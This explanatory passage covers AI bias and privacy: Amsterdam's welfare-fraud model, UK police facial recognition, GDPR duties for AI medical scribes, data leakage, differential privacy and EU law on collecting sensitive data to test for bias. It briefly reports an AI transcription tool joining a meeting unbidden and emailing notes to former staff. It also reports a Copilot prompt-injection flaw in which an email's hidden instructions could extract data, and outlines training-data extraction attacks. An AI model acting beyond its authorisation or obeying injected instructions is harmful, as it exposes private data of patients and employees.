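Many organisations respond to evidence of bias by removing sex or ethnicity from the data. This prevents a system from using the trait directly, but other information can often indicate it, such as postcodes for ethnicity or career gaps for sex. Karvonen and Marks found that language models inferred candidates' backgrounds from details such as the college they had attended. The hospital system that underrated black patients' needs did not use race as an input.

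Since January 2026, Cunningham and Witt explain, Illinois employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups when they use AI in employment decisions. A list of banned proxies can never be complete, because a model can combine several harmless-looking details into an equally good proxy. Removing every detail that correlates with sex or ethnicity would leave the model little information for making predictions.

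Deleting a trait such as sex from a model's inputs can make the system less fair. If women with a given criminal record reoffend less often than men with the same record, a model without data on sex will overestimate the women's risk. An organisation that deletes the trait from all its records, and not just from the model's inputs, also can no longer check for bias.

### The remedies and what they cost

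| Remedy | Main cost | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Better labels and samples | Collecting new data, which can take years | Low, apart from the rules on sensitive data |
| Constraints in training | Lower accuracy, or worse results for groups that the constraint ignores | A court may see it as adjusting results by group |
| A different threshold for everyone | More missed cases or more false alarms | Low, if the new threshold suits the purpose |
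| A separate threshold for each group | People with the same score receive different treatment | High: disparate treatment, and banned for US hiring tests |
| Narrowing or dropping the use | Losing what the system did well | Usually low |

Better data are the best remedy when the data cause the bias. In the hospital example, the developer reduced the bias by predicting health as well as cost. Better data help less if the groups really do differ in the predicted trait. More photographs of dark skin can make a skin-cancer model more accurate for everyone, but no amount of data will remove the conflict between measures of fairness.

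A developer can constrain training by penalising the model for differences between groups or by giving some past cases more weight than others. The finished model applies the same formula to everyone and does not need anyone's ethnicity as an input. But the developer used ethnicity to build it, and American courts have not settled whether that counts as altering test results by race, which Title VII forbids. The Justice Department's objection to changes made for racial balance could apply even to improving the data.

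Dropping a system does not necessarily make decisions fair, because the people who take over its work may also be biased. An organisation should therefore measure bias in the old procedure as well. Amsterdam is one of the few public bodies to have done so.

### Amsterdam's "Smart Check"

Amsterdam wanted a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The aim was to carry out fewer investigations than its staff did, with more of them justified and no bias against vulnerable groups. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city gave journalists its documents and code, and ran tests on the results at their request. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what the journalists found.

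The developers chose a model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 pieces of information, none of them a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on past investigations and admitted that the labels depended partly on staff's subjective judgment. The city then ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

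The model was biased against applicants with a migration background. Non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

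The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, and against non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose to equalise the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is easy to explain to the public, but it would leave honest non-Dutch applicants at greater risk of being wrongly flagged than honest Dutch ones. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones had been judged to need investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, the false positive rate would still be about 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

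To reduce the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to applications from Western nationals that had needed investigation and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for applications that had not needed investigation. This was done so that the retrained model would be less likely to associate details typical of non-Western applicants with errors. On the test data, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to parents. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

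From June to August 2023 the model screened every incoming application, this time with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also failed at its main task, since it led to more investigations but barely changed the chance that an investigation found a problem. In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

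Lighthouse Reports attributes part of the failure to the threshold. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients, so a threshold of 0.56 flagged far too many people. The city could have raised it. Nobody has convincingly explained why the bias changed direction. Reweighting corrects a pattern in one set of past cases, and the applicants of summer 2023 may have differed from those cases. Because the model had completely replaced the staff's own screening, the city could not compare the two during the pilot. If the city had left a random share of applications to staff, it would have known whether the old procedure was doing better that summer. In the earlier comparison, staff had also been biased, against women but not against foreigners.

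Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, doubts that technical corrections can fix discrimination, because an organisation can confirm it only after it has happened. She suggests that preventing fraud in the first place might be better. A benefits office could, for example, make its forms clearer, which would also help people who make innocent mistakes.

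### A stricter threshold for British police

Police in the United Kingdom had an effective remedy for bias in their facial recognition software but disliked its drawbacks. Officers use the software to compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. It scores how alike two faces are and returns possible matches that score above a threshold. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 or under.

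The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a facial recognition match, which greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The following month the council reversed the decision because forces complained of losing leads, Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025).

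That is a large drop, but it does not measure how many criminals the police would have missed. A "possible match" can be the wrong person, and removing wrong matches was the purpose of the change. To estimate the number missed, the police would have needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct. The benefit is also hard to measure. Later tests by the laboratory found that at some threshold settings the software wrongly matched black women almost 100 times as often as white women, but the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which setting is in use. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake.

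The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the problem either. Its deputy commissioner called it disappointing, in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant bias", due to come into operation in 2026. That finding is more reassuring if the test was large, because a small test can miss a real difference. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* describes an evaluation in Essex in which the system correctly recognised 94% of black men and 86% of white men, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A gap of that size would just miss the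 usual standard of significance with 100 people in each group, but would easily meet it with 200. Essex police later paused its cameras because academics had found that black people were significantly more likely to be identified, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

The national database still had a bias problem in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the police inspectorate found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. It is unclear whether the inspectors examined the old algorithm or its replacement. The Home Office had defended the system by saying that trained officers review every result, but the inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was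 only a lead that needed further enquiries before an arrest. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces government plans for new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

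## Privacy: what data a system may use and what it may reveal

Even if a face search worked equally well for every group, it would still raise the privacy question of whether the police should search photographs of people who were arrested but never convicted. People also use the word "privacy" to mean data protection, confidentiality and security.

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has started drinking heavily, while an AI tool records the conversation and drafts a note for her medical record. Her privacy depends on who knows about the drinking or can work it out. An employer who guesses it from her sick days intrudes on her privacy even without seeing the record. Data protection law regulates what organisations do with any information about an identifiable person, secret or not, so it covers the time of her appointment as well as her drinking. Confidentiality is the duty of a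 person entrusted with a secret, here the doctor, to keep it. Security means keeping intruders out and the data intact. A supplier that keeps the recording secure but trains its next product on it has probably broken data protection law and undermined the doctor's promise of confidentiality.

### One consultation under data protection law

Ambient scribes transcribe speech and use a language model to turn the transcript into a draft note, which the doctor corrects and saves. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, the medical practice is the "controller", because it decides why and how to use the data. The supplier is normally a "processor", which may act only on the practice's instructions.

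The practice first needs a **lawful basis**, one of six grounds listed in Article 6. Consent is a poor fit here because it must be freely given, and a patient in pain may not feel free to refuse. A public health service can usually rely on its public task, and a private clinic on its legitimate interests. Because health data are special category data, the practice also needs an exception under Article 9, normally the one for providing health care under a duty of secrecy. It must still tell patients about the tool, and other laws may require their agreement to the recording.

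Under **purpose limitation**, the practice may use data only for the purpose for which it collected them or for compatible purposes. If the supplier keeps recordings to improve its speech recognition, it is pursuing its own purpose, so it also becomes a controller and needs its own lawful basis and its own Article 9 exception. The exception for providing health care does not easily cover product development.

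**Data minimisation** means using no more data than the purpose requires. A microphone in a medical consultation can record more than that, such as a patient's account of her sister's divorce, without the sister's consent. The doctor can start recording after the small talk and pause on request, and the practice can send the audio without a name or patient number.

How long to keep the audio is harder to settle. If the draft note is wrong, the audio may be the only proof of what the patient said, but it is also the most revealing file in the system. A practice might delete it once the doctor has approved the note and keep only a log of the model version and the doctor's corrections. A patient who disputes the note a year later would then have no recording to rely on.

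Before it starts processing data, the practice may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires one if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people, and gives large-scale use of health data as an example. According to the regulation's recitals, processing data on one doctor's patients does not count as "large scale", but even a small practice may still need an assessment because the technology is new. The practice must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the practice must consult the data protection authority before processing begins.

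Necessity depends on whether the tool does any good. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, one scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by about a tenth compared with usual practice, and another made no clear difference. A practice that chose the second product would struggle to justify recording everyone. The section of the assessment on risks might look like this:

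| Risk | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The patient does not know about the recording | Staff ask first and offer a consultation without it | Some patients will not dare to refuse |
| The tool invents or omits a symptom | The doctor checks the note before saving it | A hurried doctor misses the error |
| The supplier reuses recordings | The contract forbids it | The practice cannot see inside the supplier's systems |
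| Someone steals the audio | Encryption and early deletion | The notes themselves are still worth stealing |

In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, a proposed class action filed in San Diego in November 2025, a patient alleges that the hospital group used an AI scribe made by the company Abridge to record his appointment that July without his consent. According to the complaint, he learned of the recording from his medical notes, which stated that he had been told about it and had agreed. He is suing under California's laws on recording conversations and on medical confidentiality. Patients cannot sue under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, which in any case lets hospitals share records with suppliers under a suitable contract.

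If the allegation about the notes is true, the system produced its own false evidence of consent. A clinic can guard against that by having staff enter the patient's answer separately before turning on the microphone.

### How a deployed system leaks

A model can reveal its training data by repeating it. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and they sometimes memorize a passage word for word, especially one that occurs many times. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200, and some contained people's contact details. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), recovered nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from one commercial model. The risk is much lower for a patient's note, which might appear in the training data only once, than for a famous novel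 with many copies online. The risk to the patient rises if a hospital fine-tunes a model on a small collection of notes and trains on the same notes repeatedly.

An attacker may also try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, that alone reveals a diagnosis. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so the attacker compares the model's confidence about one record with that of similar models trained without it. Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested strong versions of this attack on language models in 2025. The attacks beat guessing, but in realistic conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. This is more reassuring for typical patients than for unusual ones, because even when an attack is weak on average, the attacker can be almost certain about a few people whose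 records are unlike anyone else's.

In the third kind of leak, a system infers private facts from data that isn't secret. Robin Staab and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), gave language models Reddit posts and asked them to guess traits such as the writer's location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. European law partly addresses such inferences. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that information that indirectly reveals sexual orientation, such as the name of someone's spouse, counts as special category data. An organisation can therefore hold sensitive data that it never asked for. Audio from an AI medical scribe contains many such clues, since a voice can carry signs of illness that neither doctor nor patient has mentioned.

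Much leakage happens in daily use, without an attack, such as when a doctor pastes a referral letter into a consumer chatbot or a supplier's engineers read logs while looking for a fault. In Ontario, a doctor who had left a hospital still had its meeting invitations in a personal calendar. A transcription tool that the doctor installed in 2024, which the hospital had never bought, joined a meeting about liver patients by itself. It then emailed its notes to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The province's privacy commissioner investigated.

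### Controls and their limits

**Removing identifiers** is the usual first step. HIPAA treats records as de-identified if the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, and has no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone. European law distinguishes pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone holds the key, from anonymous data, which nobody can realistically trace to a person. Free text rarely becomes anonymous, because a transcript without a name may still describe the only vet in a small town, who has twins and a rare blood disease. Language models make such tracing easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues linked pseudonymous forum accounts to professional profiles, finding up to two-thirds of the true matches with 90% of their answers correct.

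**Access control** limits who can open which record. It works less well when an AI assistant acts with its user's permissions, because the assistant may follow instructions hidden in something it reads. In June 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract a company's internal data by sending a single email, even if nobody clicked on it.

Local processing keeps the audio on the practice's own machines, so the supplier has no copy. The practice must then maintain and protect the system itself, which a two-doctor surgery probably won't do well, though a large hospital may. The practice may also have to use a weaker model that makes more mistakes in the notes.

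Contracts that bar reuse are essential because most suppliers could otherwise find a use for the recordings. Any clause on "de-identified" data needs checking, since it may permit much of what the rest of the contract forbids. Even a good contract cannot stop a court from ordering a supplier to keep data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until September. Only data that a supplier never received or had already deleted are safe from such an order.

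### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Differential privacy requires a result to be nearly as likely with a person's data as without it, so anyone who sees the result learns little about that person. ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be. At zero, the result does not depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless.

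Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, shows how this works. A clinic wants to know how many patients have taken illegal drugs. Each patient secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has taken drugs | 75% | 25% |
| Has not | 25% | 75% |

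Someone who has taken drugs is three times as likely to answer "yes" as someone who has not, and the reverse is true for "no". So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The clinic can still estimate the overall rate. If *p* is the true share, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. If 40% say "yes", then p = (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 30%. For a single patient who said "yes", the probability that she has taken drugs rises from 30% to 56%. She loses some privacy, but she can still say that her answer came from the coin toss.

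The privacy loss adds up over repeated questions. If the clinic asks the same patient five times, with fresh coins each time, the ratio can reach 3⁵ = 243 and ε is about 5.5. An organisation therefore needs to set a limit on the total loss, called a "privacy budget", and stop asking when it reaches that limit.

The noise makes the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 patients, the 95% margin of error around the 30% is about 6 percentage points, against 3 if everyone had told the truth. Getting back to 3 would take more than four times as many patients. For a minority of 100 patients within the survey, the margin is 19 points, so an estimate of 30% would give a range of 11% to 49% for the true figure. Small groups are also affected most in machine learning, where Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that training with differential privacy lowered accuracy most for groups that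 were already under-represented. Patients with rare conditions are the easiest to pick out of a dataset, so they benefit most from the protection, but they also lose the most accuracy.

To train a model with differential privacy, a developer limits how far any one example can shift the model at each step, then adds random noise. Google trained its VaultGemma language model entirely this way and released it in September 2025, with an ε of 2 and a tiny allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Google detected no memorisation, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers each stretch of about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) rather than each person, so someone who appears in many documents gets weaker protection.

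Differential privacy does not prevent inferences from general patterns. If a study establishes that a certain voice tremor indicates Parkinson's disease, the finding applies equally to people who took no part in the study. Differential privacy also cannot help with the scribe's main output, because a medical note has to be exactly right about one named person.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

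The GDPR's duties apply only to personal data, and the EU is considering whether to narrow the definition of that term. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its "Digital Omnibus". The AI half of the package became the July 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, but the data half, which includes the GDPR changes, is still under negotiation.

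At present, data are personal if they relate to someone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. The Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. The Commission wanted to add a similar rule to the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person, even if a later recipient could.

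Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, supports this, arguing that the test should be what an organisation can realistically do, not what anyone might do with a hypothetical tool. The campaign network EDRi objects in *Assessment of the first draft* that the same dataset would be personal data for one company in a supply chain and not for the next, so companies would have to reclassify data whenever they combined it or passed it on. The EU's data protection supervisor warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Work like that of Lermen and colleagues complicates the argument for the change, because if re-identification keeps getting cheaper, fewer organisations can truthfully claim that they are unable to do it, and datasets that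 were previously outside the law may come under it.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the new definition in its first draft in February 2026. It also removed the Commission's power to set technical criteria for pseudonymisation and made the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national authorities, responsible for guidance instead.

The same draft deleted the proposed rewrite of Article 22, which restricts decisions made without human involvement. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Commission wanted to turn a right not to be subject to such decisions into a list of cases in which they are allowed. The proposal would also have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. An online lender, for example, could have automated its refusals even though it employed loan officers.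 The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, brought back a rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject". According to Barczentewicz, the point about contracts now appears only in a recital, which can guide interpretation but is not binding.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, two weeks after a first attempt failed (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The position leaves the definition of personal data unchanged but keeps part of the Commission's idea in a new Article 25a. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party who cannot identify the people they describe, but would count again if that party passed them to someone who can (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Anyone who processes data on another organisation's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. A scribe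 supplier working for a medical practice would therefore still be covered if it replaced names with codes, while a research company that received the coded transcripts for its own use might not be.

The October text also contains an article that allows companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of their "legitimate interest", without consent. The May draft had reduced this article to a recital. The privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that the article's safeguards repeat duties that apply anyway. It also claims that such processing would automatically be lawful, which seems too strong. On Cornelißen's reading, a company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, as Article 6 already requires. But noyb is right that the article adds little protection, and a company that does this weighing itself will rarely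 decide against its own interest.

A narrower exception allows sensitive data to remain in training data only if they are there incidentally. A developer that finds such data must erase them or, if that is impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs. The May draft expressly excluded data that users enter as prompts. Health information in a recorded consultation is hardly incidental, so this exception should not allow a supplier of AI scribes to train on data from its customers' patients.

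Some smaller changes would affect the practice more directly. The May draft would replace national lists of processing that requires an impact assessment with a single EU list and a common template. Under the October position, organisations would have to report a data breach to the authority only if it was likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. The practice would still nearly always have to report a leak of consultation recordings, because of the risk it would be likely to create.

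These changes are still proposals. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The two institutions can begin negotiating a final text only after Parliament votes. The existing definition and Article 22 apply until they agree on one.

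## Collecting sensitive data in order to measure bias

The rules that protect an applicant's ethnicity from misuse can also prevent an organisation from finding out whether its system disadvantages an ethnic group. The conflict comes down to a short argument:

1. To measure disparate impact, an organisation must know which group each person belongs to.
2. Privacy law restricts the collection of that information.
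3. An organisation that obeys the restriction may therefore be unable to show that it does not discriminate.

### How far the argument holds

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Marvin van Bekkum, 2025) supports the claim about group data with an example based on Dutch student grants. Students who live away from home receive more money, and a system uses students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home to look for those who falsely claim to live away. Ethnicity is not one of these variables, but they could be proxies for it, alone or in combination. To find out, the grants agency has to compare them with the students' actual ethnicity. Public statistics by postcode would not be enough, because they describe everyone who lives in an area and not just the students with grants.

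However, the agency needs this information only for a large enough sample, and some tests don't need it at all. For example, testers can swap the names on identical CVs from invented applicants. The auditors of the real grants system had no ethnicity data at first, so they checked whether it disadvantaged groups that the law does not specifically protect. Neither method can show whether a rule about distance from the parental home disadvantages one ethnic group.

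The GDPR restricts the use of special category data, which covers only four of the six grounds on which EU directives forbid discrimination: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. An employer can compare women with men, or older applicants with younger ones, under the ordinary data protection rules. To use data on the other four grounds, the employer needs an exception, and an applicant's explicit consent, like a patient's, is often invalid because it is not freely given. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that provided an exception for testing AI, but the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 comes close. It allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about individuals. In the United States, mortgage lenders must ask for borrowers' race, while most other lenders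 are not allowed to.

So the argument holds for a European organisation that wants to test a real system for ethnic bias and has no exception to rely on. But collecting more data is not always better. The Dutch benefits office used its data on nationality to raise people's risk scores.

### The EU's exception

The AI Act originally addressed this problem in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias. The European Commission's 2021 draft, quoted in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025) ("The tension between non-discrimination law and data protection law"), mainly required strong security and limits on re-use. The version that became law in 2024 also banned sharing the data and required providers to delete them.

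Van Bekkum points out that the exception in Article 10(5) did not cover deployers, bias that arises when someone uses a system in a setting it was not designed for, or systems outside the high-risk list, such as dating apps. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the dating app Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but the exception would not have let Breeze collect the data it needed to do so.

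Article 10(5) never applied, because the July 2026 regulation replaced it with Article 4a. Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, so organisations can use it now, well before the high-risk duties begin. The European Union explains in the recitals that providers should be able to look for bias while they prepare for those duties.

Article 4a lets providers and deployers of any AI system or model use sensitive data, but only to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Breeze could probably rely on Article 4a. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for such biases, but Article 4a expressly creates no duty for anyone else, so a deployer can choose not to measure them.

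Everyone who uses the exception must show that it is "strictly necessary" to process the data. Van Bekkum interprets this through the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, under which an organisation must choose the least intrusive measure that achieves the purpose. An employer that suspects ethnic bias could therefore justify asking a sample of applicants about ethnicity, but probably not asking all of them about religion and sexual orientation as well. It must also meet six conditions:

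- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, protects them.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
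- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

These conditions apply in addition to the GDPR, so the employer still needs a lawful basis and must tell applicants what it is doing. For recruitment tools, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into practical questions, such as whether the logs record every time someone opens the data.

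The ban on sharing is a problem when an employer knows its applicants' ethnicity but a vendor runs the model. The vendor can send the scores to the employer, which can compare them by ethnicity and return only the totals for each group.

The duty to delete is harder to reconcile with monitoring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the exception assumes an organisation will hold sensitive data only briefly to measure bias, whereas AI agents need continuing checks. The objection applies to other systems too, since the bias in Amsterdam's welfare model changed direction between the test and the pilot. An organisation could set a retention period long enough for several checks or collect new data each time, but Article 4a does not specify a maximum period.

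### What the data protection authorities wanted

The Commission's November 2025 proposal was looser than the final text. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded in January with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported a wider exception in principle, because no list of high-risk systems can be complete and because undetected bias may harm more people than testing for it does. But they asked for several changes.

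| Request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Require "strict" necessity, not just necessity | Yes, for everyone |
| Limit the exception to biases that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | Yes |
| Outside high-risk systems, allow it only if the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious" | No such threshold |
| Give examples of other systems that need testing | One example: tools that score applications for public permits or licences |
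| Clarify whether testing is a duty or an option | An option, except for providers of high-risk systems |
| Recognise that data protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervision | Not mentioned in Article 4a |

The lack of a threshold for seriousness may matter less than it seems, since an organisation would struggle to show that it strictly needs people's health data to correct a trivial bias. The wider scope also removes an odd incentive. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the old rule made a provider either forgo testing on sensitive traits or argue that its own system was high-risk.

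The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, including on bias detection, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. No draft appears to have come out by early December.

### Surveys and trusted third parties

Permission to process sensitive data does not oblige anyone to provide it. The simplest way to collect it is a voluntary survey. An employer, for example, can store the answers separately from job applications and use a code to link them to the outcomes. People who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer, and missing answers can hide a large gap in outcomes between groups. Asking after the hiring decision can reduce their fear, but rejected applicants then have little reason to reply.

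Alternatively, a trusted third party can hold the group data. The organisation sends a list of people and their results to the third party, which matches the list with its own records and returns only totals for each group. Statistics Netherlands later did this for the student grants system, using its records of migration background. The totals showed that the system had selected students with a non-European background more often than others.

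This arrangement probably complies with the ban on sharing if the third party already holds the group data lawfully, because the organisation sends the third party only results. An employer that had collected ethnicity data under Article 4a could not share it. The method also works only for characteristics the third party has recorded. A population register, for example, may contain people's country of birth but not their religion or sexual orientation. Totals for very small groups can identify individuals, so the third party has to withhold those totals.

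### Guessing ethnicity from names and addresses

American lenders and regulators often infer race, because most lenders are not allowed to ask for it. The usual method combines the racial makeup of people with the applicant's surname with the share of each racial group that lives in the applicant's area. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are black and 60% are white, and that 0.5% of all black Americans but only 0.1% of white Americans live in the applicant's district. The weights are 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the estimated probability that the applicant is black is 0.20 ÷ 0.26, or 77%. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on this method in a case against the car lender Ally, which ended in a $98 million settlement in 2013.

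The EU Court of Justice held in a 2023 case against Meta that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed about a person is correct. An organisation that infers people's ethnicity instead of asking for it therefore still needs an exception.

Wrong guesses also distort the result. Suppose 1,600 majority and 400 minority applicants take a test, and 50% of the majority and 30% of the minority pass. A method for guessing applicants' groups is right for 80% of each group. It therefore labels 640 people as minority, half of them wrongly. Of these, 96 minority and 160 majority applicants pass, so the measured minority pass rate is 40% instead of 30%.

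| | True groups | Inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| Majority pass rate | 50% | 48.8% |
| Minority pass rate | 30% | 40% |
| Gap | 20 points | 8.8 points |
| Ratio of pass rates | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The test clearly fails the four-fifths rule, but with the inferred groups it appears to meet it. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to who passes within each group, the general formula is:

Measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

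Here *a* is the share of people labelled majority who are really minority (80 of 1,360, or 5.9%), and *b* is the share labelled minority who are really majority (50%). The measured gap is therefore 20 × 0.441 = 8.8 points. An auditor who knows *a* and *b* can divide the measured gap by 0.441 to recover the true gap. But estimating *a* and *b* requires knowing the ethnicity of a sample of people, so the auditor still needs sensitive data, though for fewer people.

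Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose 50% of majority applicants pass. Half of the minority applicants live in segregated districts, and 20% of them pass, compared with 40% of the other half. If the method recognises only the minority applicants in segregated districts and labels everyone else majority, the measured gap grows from 20 to about 29 points. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues found in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) that inferring race from location generally overstated gaps in US mortgage data when they assigned each applicant to a single group. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a gap between inferred groups understates the real one.

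### Encrypted and noisy statistics

Cryptography can produce the totals without any one organisation seeing a person's answer. An applicant's device codes her answer as 1 for minority or 0 for majority and splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, for example −512 for the employer and 513 for an auditor. The employer and the auditor each add up their own numbers for everyone who passed. When they combine their sums, the random parts cancel out and leave the number of minority applicants who passed. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to measure pay gaps without revealing their payrolls to each other. The answers stay private only if the employer and the auditor do not pool the individual numbers, and people must still be willing to answer.

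Adding noise protects people even from whoever collects the answers. If applicants use the coin-toss method described earlier, a quarter of each group gives the wrong answer on purpose. With two groups of equal size, a true gap of 20 points is then measured as 10. The tester knows the error rate, unlike someone who guesses from names, and can correct for it by doubling the result. This also doubles the margin of error.

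### Private training and accuracy for minorities

Privacy protection can also create unequal results by changing the model itself. In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced accuracy for under-represented groups in tasks such as recognising sex and age from faces. This loss comes partly from the cap that differential privacy puts on each training example's influence. A model makes larger errors on examples unlike the rest, so learning from them requires larger corrections, which the cap reduces.

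Later researchers found the effect even with small imbalances between groups and weak privacy guarantees. However, de Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that it arose mainly because developers reused training settings chosen for ordinary models. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on six datasets with small neural networks. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Choosing the settings for private training removed the extra gap on one of those four, narrowed it on another and made no significant difference on the other two.

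The result also depended on the measure. In employment data comparing people with and without difficulty seeing, the gap in AUC widened but the gap in accuracy did not. None of the comparisons was between ethnic groups, and one was between handwritten digits, so the size of the effect for an ethnic minority is still unknown. Demelius and colleagues also tested a training method designed to reduce the disparity by scaling down all corrections together. It rarely made the disparity worse, but it did not reliably reduce it.

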